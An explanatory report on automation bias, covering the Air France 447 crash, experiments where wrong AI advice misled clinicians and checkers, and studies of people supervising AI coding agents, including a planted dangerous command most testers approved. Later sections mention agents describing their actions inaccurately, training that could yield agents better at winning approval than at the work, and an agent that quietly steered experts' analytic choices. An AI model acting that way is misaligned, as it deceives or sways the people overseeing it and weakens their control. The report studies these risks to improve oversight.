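On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The French investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the emergency, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected.

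The flying pilot took control about a second later. He corrected the aircraft's roll to the right but also pulled the nose up. The other pilot noticed within about 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings. He soon saw that they were climbing and told his colleague to go back down. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing, from 35,000 feet to about 38,000.

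Starting at 2:10:51, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot at the controls kept pulling it up. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the water less than three minutes later.

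The out-of-the-loop account explains some of this well. The automation handed over a difficult task without notice, at an altitude where the pilots had little experience of flying by hand. According to the BEA, neither co-pilot had received training in high-altitude manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. The flying pilot also faced the problem Bainbridge described of having to work out which strange signs came from the original fault and which from his own actions. The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but by the time they were correct again, the aircraft was in a stall that the crew never recognised.

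Other parts of the accident fit less well. The flying pilot acted almost at once, and his early inputs put the aircraft in danger. The co-pilots had also been active before the emergency, changing course two minutes earlier to avoid bad weather. The BEA thought startle helped explain the excessive inputs, and it also described poor cooperation between the pilots. Both can also disrupt a crew that has been flying by hand all day.

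The cockpit's design made the situation harder to understand. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and silenced the stall warning, so the warning could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The flight director, which shows the pilot what inputs to make, disappeared and reappeared. At times its guidance may have encouraged him to keep the nose up. The pilots had no direct display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

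The investigators also studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed while cruising. Those crews had also been supervising an autopilot, and they kept control. Being out of the loop may have made the accident more likely, but it can't alone explain why this crew crashed. The BEA recommended more training in manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the wings' angle to the air.

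## How large is the effect when people use AI advice?

In experiments that also measured people's accuracy without help, the effect of wrong AI advice ranged from a drop of 32 percentage points to a rise of 18. Much of the variation seems to come from how hard the advice was to check and how much people already knew about the task. Nearly all of these experiments used an AI that was wrong far more often than most employers would accept, so they are better evidence that AI can mislead people than of how often it does.

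### Early evidence from medicine

Computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on an image, came into use in mammography in the 1980s, as Rainey, Bond and colleagues recount in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025). Several studies found that the technology could make radiologists perform worse, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

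Hospitals also adopted clinical decision support, software that interprets tests or warns about prescriptions. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. In another study, incorrect alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

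The heart-trace study is useful because it counted harm to patients. It also implies that clinicians corrected about three-quarters of the computer's mistakes, but the acceptance rate alone can't show how many of the traces they would have misread without the computer.

### Why an unaided comparison matters

The same gap affects the experiment that Sánchez considers the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggestions that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

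| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Across all 27 radiologists, accuracy averaged about 81% when the AI's suggestion was right and 27% when it was wrong. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how much of this 54-point gap came from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy and how much from right ones raising it. If the radiologists would have been right 80% of the time on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 53 points and right ones hardly helped. If they would have been right 55% of the time, wrong suggestions lowered it by 28 points and right ones raised it by 26. Choosing the wrong category is also a milder error than it may sound, because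 it doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the experiment still shows that AI advice can sway radiologists at every level. But it doesn't measure how often this would happen in a clinic, where the AI would be real and make fewer mistakes.

Rainey and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy, and their results show how misleading the final figures can be. In a 2021 online study, 94 student and qualified radiographers judged whether X-rays of hands and arms showed an abnormality. Each person judged three of 21 examinations, first without help, then with a heatmap of the areas the AI had focused on, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no answer and its confidence. The AI had done well on laboratory test images but got only 12 of these 21 examinations right.

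When the AI was right, average accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%, but only the rise was statistically significant. Participants started out more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong, so the final figures alone understate how much difference it made whether the AI was right.

These participants did little better than guessing, which would give 50% on a yes-or-no question. About 43% of them viewed the X-rays on a phone and only 3% on a diagnostic workstation. Their first answers were also about single images and their last ones about whole examinations, so the AI may not have caused all of the change.

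### Missed cancers and false alarms

A more realistic test used a commercial AI tool's own mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes this pilot study, which Yan Chen and colleagues published in July 2026. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 cases without AI, then read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 healthy women in whom it marked something suspicious.

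The median reader caught 71% of those 14 cancers without the AI and only 39% with it. The cancers missed with the AI were omission errors, because the tool had flagged nothing. But when the AI wrongly flagged healthy women, its advice made readers more accurate: they correctly cleared 21% of these women without the AI and 39% with it.

The tool's scores may explain this odd result. It gave each suspicious area a score from 0 to 100 and displayed any area that scored at least 10. In one healthy woman's mammogram, it marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious in that mammogram without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the researchers counted the tool's marks as false alarms.

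Both results fit what signal detection theory calls a stricter criterion. When the tool displays nothing, or only a low score, a reader has reason to think cancer is less likely and to require more evidence before recalling the woman. This is a sensible way to use a good tool, but it makes readers less likely to catch the cancers the tool misses.

On the missed cancers, the readers' eye movements changed only slightly, from 0.47 fixations per second without the AI to 0.44 with it. This change seems unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, so readers may have seen some of these cancers and dismissed them. The overall fixation rate can't confirm this because it doesn't show whether they looked at the cancer itself. All ten readers also worked without AI first, so anything else that changed between the two rounds would affect the comparison.

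### Doctors who could ignore the advice

Qazi and colleagues tested whether a language model would still mislead doctors who had learned about AI's weaknesses and could choose whether to ask for its opinion. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025.

The 44 physicians worked in Pakistan and had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their ordinary references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the original recommendations and half to receive versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then graded each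 answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

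These averages probably understate the harm from a single wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If all the harm fell on the other half, the loss on those cases was about 28 points on the main score. If the 30% who never consulted ChatGPT were also unaffected, the loss on those cases was about 40 points among those who did consult it.

But Qazi's trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so some of that loss may be the missed benefit of good advice rather than harm from flawed advice. Sánchez describes another trial of 50 physicians, in which access to GPT-4 raised scores by only 2 points over ordinary references. If good advice helped Qazi's physicians as little as that, most of the difference was harm. This is only a hint, because the two trials used different doctors and cases.

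All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the model's age matters less. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but a doctor could find them just as hard to spot.

The harm may also depend little on whether the advice comes from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

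### How hard the error is to check

In the largest experiment, the size of the effect depended heavily on the kind of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, hired 2,784 people in the United States through an online work platform. Each person checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The table was on the screen, with the rules for choosing a figure below it. The researchers had written the AI's answers, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. Four of the last seven figures were wrong.

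Participants caught 82% of the errors when the AI got the digits wrong and about 77% when it copied a number from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the definitions in the rules to spot the error.

Deference should not be blamed for all of the errors that participants let through. For another table, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Recognising that it was right required knowing that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. People who deferred to the AI would have accepted the figure, so many participants were probably confused about the rules. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the effects of deference and confusion.

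Beck and colleagues also made half of the participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also kept more of its correct answers. This made them slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Neither did making the AI's first three answers all right or all wrong. People who saw three early errors were not noticeably more careful with the next seven answers.

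In the pharmacy trial, pharmacists compared two pictures, which is an easier check, and the software's wrong approvals hardly changed how many misfilled vials they caught. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis for a similar reason. A doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

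### Experience

Experience usually reduces the effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI but only 23% of the time with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, but the pattern matches the one Dratsch's group found.

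Evidence from autism diagnosis supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide from children's medical notes whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. Each person judged two cases alone and two with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees got none of 4 decisions right and fully trained clinicians got 4 of 6 right. When it was right, trainees got 11 of 16 right and fully trained clinicians got 9 of 16.

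All ten decisions with wrong advice concerned two children, so the difference could easily reflect who happened to get which case. In one of the two cases, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. When the software suggested otherwise, only two of six participants reached the right answer. Without the software, three of six did, so the other three overlooked or discounted the sentence even though no software contradicted it.

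Experience can also make people overconfident. The trained clinicians in that study may have ignored good suggestions, like the dermatologists mentioned earlier. A specialist who rarely changes her mind is seldom misled by the AI's errors, but she also gains little when it is right.

### The estimates side by side

The table shows accuracy in these experiments and in the two trials with pharmacists and nurses described earlier. "Accuracy" means something different in almost every row, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

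| Study | People and task | How often the AI was wrong | Accuracy unaided | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, categorising mammograms | 12 of 40 | not measured | 81% | 27% |
| AuntMinnie | 10 readers, cancers that the AI missed | 28 of 60 overall | 71% | does not apply | 39% |
| AuntMinnie | The same readers, healthy women whom the AI flagged | 28 of 60 overall | 21% | does not apply | 39% |
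| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | 9 readers, scans with a false AI mark | 10 of 20 | 62% | does not apply | 44% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students, arm and hand X-rays | 9 of 21 | 49% where the AI was right, 62% where it was wrong | 63% | 58% |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians and trainees, autism referrals | 10 of 42 decisions | 67% | 63% | 40% |
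| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians, diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 in one group | not measured | 85% | 73%, with half the advice wrong |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers, checking emissions figures | 4 of 7 | not measured | not reported | 31% to 82%, by type of error |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 nurses and physicians, judging AI recommendations | 11 of 21 | not measured | 84% | 50% |
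| Lester and colleagues | 30 pharmacists, catching misfilled vials | about 21% | 81% | 94% | 80% |

The size of the effect probably depends partly on whether people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Rainey's participants did, and wrong advice lowered their performance by about 5 points. In the breast-screening study, readers could see the AI's marks while deciding, and their performance fell by 32 points when it marked nothing. These tasks differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits Fogliato's experiment with veterinary radiologists.

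Time pressure may also make people rely more on AI advice. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people anchored more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) says that reviews from 2025 also found automation bias more common under time pressure. But wrong advice still misled many of the physicians in Qazi's study, who had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than a screening reader spends on a mammogram.

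Attitudes toward AI were the strongest predictor of accuracy in Beck's experiment. People who disliked AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of its correct answers. Fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about attitudes, and people who dislike AI may differ in other ways from those who like it.

The result also depends on the AI being wrong often. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and accepts 65% of correct answers, while an enthusiast catches 60% and accepts 75%. If four in seven of the AI's answers are wrong, the sceptic is right about 71% of the time and the enthusiast about 66%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic is right about 66% of the time and the enthusiast about 74%. An employer who hired sceptics because of this experiment might therefore get worse results with an accurate AI.

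Most of the studies in the table looked for harm, and the wider literature is more favourable. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 121 reported positive results. They warn against treating this as a measure of how well human-AI teams work, because many of the studies took place in controlled settings and few measured patient outcomes.

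### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers make the AI err often so that they have enough errors to measure. If Dratsch's AI had been wrong in 1 case in 100, each radiologist would probably have seen one error or none. The high error rate affects the results in two opposite ways.

The first is to exaggerate the total damage. Let e be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, U people's unaided accuracy on those cases, and W their accuracy when they see the wrong advice. The extra mistakes per case are then

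e × (U − W)

In the breast-screening study, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%), and readers detected those cancers 32 percentage points less often with the AI than without it. At those rates, the AI would miss 175 of 500 cancers, and readers using it would overlook about 56 more of those 175 than without it. If the AI missed only 5% of cancers, the extra misses would fall to about 8.

The second effect is to understate the share of the AI's errors that people let through. Someone who sees an AI fail every few minutes has good reason to distrust it. In Rainey's study, average trust fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale after only three examinations. People who almost never see a failure check less, and they miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. If rarity lowered detection of the AI's missed cancers from 39% to 20%, an AI that missed 5% of 500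 cancers would cause about 13 extra misses instead of 8. That is still far fewer than 56, but each error would be more likely to reach a patient.

Real errors may also occur in harder cases than planted ones. If the AI misses only the faintest cancers, readers might have missed most of them anyway, so its misses would do less harm. Researchers who write their own errors can make them easier or harder to notice than real ones, so their studies could overstate or understate the harm from real errors.

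No patient depended on the answers in any of these experiments. People might take more care at work, but they are also busier there, and the radiologists in the 2013 mammogram study missed far more cancers at work than in a test. Researchers could use that study's method to get a better estimate for AI. They would slowly add a few cases that the AI gets wrong to a clinic's normal workload and randomly choose which readers see its advice.

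## What happens when people supervise AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents approve nearly all of the agents' permission requests. In a test with more than 1,000 people, most also approved a dangerous action. Supervisors also tend to adopt an agent's choices on questions that have no right answer. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells one of these agents and benefits if customers let it work with fewer interruptions.

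### Why approving actions is harder than judging advice

The doctors and pharmacists in the experiments on AI advice judged one recommendation at a time and had no other work to do. A user gives a coding agent a goal, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes. Depending on the settings, it may stop many times to ask for permission.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent gives the user two roles at once. A developer who wants a bug fixed also has to judge whether each step is safe, and time spent judging delays the fix. Checking interrupts her work, whereas it is part of a pharmacist's job.

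According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts in the company's coding agent require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A developer who spent 20 seconds on each of 200 prompts would lose more than an hour.

Many requests are also hard to judge on their own. A command that deletes a folder may be harmless tidying or may destroy the only copy of a customer's data, depending on what the folder contains and what the agent did ten steps earlier. To tell the difference, the developer has to keep track of the agent's plan, its tools and its earlier results, which appear faster than she can read them. The agent's explanation may not help, because agents sometimes describe their actions inaccurately.

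A mistaken approval can also do immediate harm. Once a developer approves a deletion, the agent carries it out, whereas a wrong diagnosis from an AI has no effect until a doctor acts on it, and someone else may catch the error first.

Developers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a great deal of time, but they won't reveal commands that depart from the plan or faults that the tests don't cover.

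### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's August post reports that users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because most of the commands were probably safe. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

This suggests that the same people can engage critically with an agent when it asks them a different kind of question. Plans come up less often than commands, and developers have views on how to do their own projects. But users often reject a plan just to ask for a different one. The 39% figure shows that users don't approve plans automatically, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

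Many users had also turned off some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that users still saw, and much of the agent's work went ahead without anyone approving it.

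### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out how people would respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because the vendor had changed only the displayed text.

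The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of manual approval, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures for how often the two disagreed are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
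| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have made almost no difference. If the testers and the check had both examined every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

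They also stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline would fit both the vigilance decrement and the habit of approving that a long run of harmless requests encourages. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the vendor chose the timing at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

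The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would stop such a command at work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. Someone who guesses that she is in a test environment also has little reason to refuse anything. But dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary use than one per session, and people miss more of what is rare, as in the 2013 mammogram study. It's hard to say which effect is stronger.

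The post also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check blocked harmless commands in this study. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but would be useless in practice. Without the false-alarm rates, we can't tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or had become very reluctant to block anything.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in. Developers may well have kept manual approval on for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval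 look less safe than it was.

Anthropic published these findings to justify a change to its product, and reported that business customers who adopted the automated check completed about 25% more code submissions. Its commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason alone. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice doesn't necessarily contradict its findings, since examining a few important actions closely is a different task from clicking through hundreds of routine ones.

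### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Agents also make choices that nobody would call dangerous or even wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far experts let an agent make such choices for them. All three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme.

In a study described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), 50 people who practise causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each participant analysed the data with Claude Code and then recommended either expanding the programme to all farms or ending it. The analysis required them to make four decisions, and for each one the paper lists two options that an analyst could reasonably have defended.

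| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By how much they produce | Every farm equally |
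| What to recommend | End the programme | Expand it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agent had instructions to make an honest case, never to falsify data, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's influence, because someone who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time by chance. The measured effect of the coin flip was 72 percentage points. This matches the agreement rate, since if the agent determined 72% of the decisions and participants made the other 28% independently, they would agree with it in 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 86% of cases.

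Much of this influence probably came from the agent speaking first. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of these participants may not have had an opinion for the agent to change.

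That can't be the whole explanation, because people often abandoned a choice they had already made. When the agent argued for the other option, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed with them. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

Afterwards, 77% of the participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An article in The Transmitter describes a similar result from before AI agents. Listings with manipulated prices influenced estate agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

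The 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks. People asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it without saying who suggested it, and participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. But a manager reading such a justification couldn't tell how much of the judgment came from the agent, whatever the analyst believed.

### Is it an error to defer when no answer is right?

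The term overreliance doesn't fit a choice between two defensible options. If one analyst measured yield per hectare because the agent suggested it, and another got the opposite suggestion, neither did anything wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues make this point about earlier research, which generally assumes there is a correct answer to judge reliance against.

Automation bias is a better fit because it concerns how someone reaches a decision. An analyst who adopts the agent's preference without considering the alternative hasn't weighed the evidence herself, even if her choice is reasonable. But some participants who agreed with the agent may have thought about its argument and found it convincing, and being persuaded by a good argument isn't really a bias. If they made a mistake, it was hearing only one side when they could have requested an equally good case for the other.

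Deferring may even be sensible for someone with limited time and no strong view. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The improvement can be attributed to the agent only if the two groups were otherwise alike. If the agent did cause it, an analyst who worked alone to protect her independence would often have produced a worse analysis.

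The harm is easier to see when many analysts use the same agent. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without telling it which side to favour, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams study a question with that agent and all reach the same conclusion, a reader may count ten independent judgments when there was little more than one. Ordinary review wouldn't reveal the problem, because a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none.

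The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Participants assigned an agent that favoured expansion were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend it, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). By then, participants had an estimate of the programme's benefit and knew that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. They could compare the two, so they had less need of the agent's advice.

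However, the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. The coin flips for those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. With 50 participants, that is a difference of about ten people, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. But the result suggests that a user can reject an agent's final advice, think she decided independently, and still rely on an estimate the agent shaped.

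The trial probably shows more influence than an ordinary agent would have, because its agent was told to argue for one side. The task also used synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to sway when they care less about the outcome. An analyst whose career depended on the result might have asked for the other side of the argument. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with people's own projects.

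### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions manually but did not intervene less in every way, which suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain the change. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

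But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the difference as users shifting from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, because someone who approves each step has less reason to interrupt. There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may take on harder projects, which need more correction. Manual approval was the default, so some users may have turned it off simply because they found the setting. People who stay with a product for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

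People can also interrupt an agent for reasons other than safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed. These figures show that many experienced users were still paying some attention, but not whether they would notice a dangerous command.

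Interrupting an agent works only if someone is watching it. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's interviews with 12 people who used agents. Ten said they watched their agents to catch errors, yet 11 switched to other work while the agent ran, and seven of those went on their phones or social media. One daily user admitted not knowing what the agent was doing, adding, "I basically trust it." Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they weaken the assumption that people who turn off the prompts monitor the agent instead.

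Interrupting also comes too late for some actions. A developer can usually undo an unwanted edit to her code, but she can't recall an email and may not be able to restore a deleted database. Software is also unusually easy to supervise after the fact, because developers can run a program to see whether it works. The strategy may work less well in law, medicine or finance, where checking the result can take as much expertise as producing it.

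### Should a person approve every step?

People in this debate mainly disagree about whether to improve human review or rely on it less. Hardly anyone defends asking people to approve a long stream of routine actions.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign agents around the needs of the person overseeing them. Their central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", applies Bainbridge's argument to agents. They also suggest that the problem could reinforce itself. Companies often train AI systems on human approval, so if tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training may produce agents that are better at getting approved but no better at the work. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

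The paper proposes that agents ask for approval less often and at better-chosen moments, and that they group related actions so that a person can judge them together. Employers would also have to schedule breaks, give people practice without AI, and reward scrutiny as well as output. The paper bases its argument on other people's research and doesn't test whether these changes would help anyone catch more errors.

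Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but with an agent they have to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This second reply is weaker, because the February data suggest that users do change how they supervise within a few hundred sessions, although the data can't show whether they change for the better.

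Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records of the agent's actions would solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation helps only if someone reads it critically. They disagree that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that agents with many users will always face conflicting needs, and that approval from inattentive people is a poor guide for training.

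Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and senior engineer at Amazon Security, would rely less on the human in the loop, as he explained in a June 2026 interview with The Register, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. The interview draws on his 2017 talk about the normalisation of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice. His example is a hospital emergency room, where new staff run to every alarm but gradually stop responding because the patient is nearly always fine. He says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

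*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes the alternative, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automated safeguards limit what it can do, and logs record which person the agent was acting for. If an agent's script causes an outage, that person is responsible even though she never approved the script. Hembree also notes that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each action.

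This kind of responsibility gives people a reason to set up an agent carefully. But it doesn't stop a harmful action in progress, and it may be unfair to someone who couldn't realistically have foreseen that action. Most of the protection would have to come from the permissions and automated safeguards.

The same idea about shortcuts can support the opposite conclusion. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the security researcher Johann Rehberger warned that organisations were skipping human oversight of AI because "it worked last time", and were mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security. The shortcut he describes is removing the person, rather than approving without reading, as in Brandwine's account. Both can happen in the same company, since managers who see that approvals have become a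 formality may drop them without adding a better safeguard.

In its February report, Anthropic took a position on regulation close to Brandwine's. It argued that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The tester study supports the first half of that argument but offers little evidence on the second, because nobody in it could monitor an agent and step in.

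By a rough calculation, routine approval can quickly stop being worthwhile. Suppose a dangerous command would cost $10,000, and each prompt takes five seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour, or about 14 cents. If she catches 17% of dangerous commands, as the testers did early on, the prompts pay for themselves when more than about one command in 12,000 is dangerous. If she catches 5%, that minimum rises to about one in 3,600. Both minimums would be higher if the prompts also broke her concentration, and lower if the possible loss were larger.

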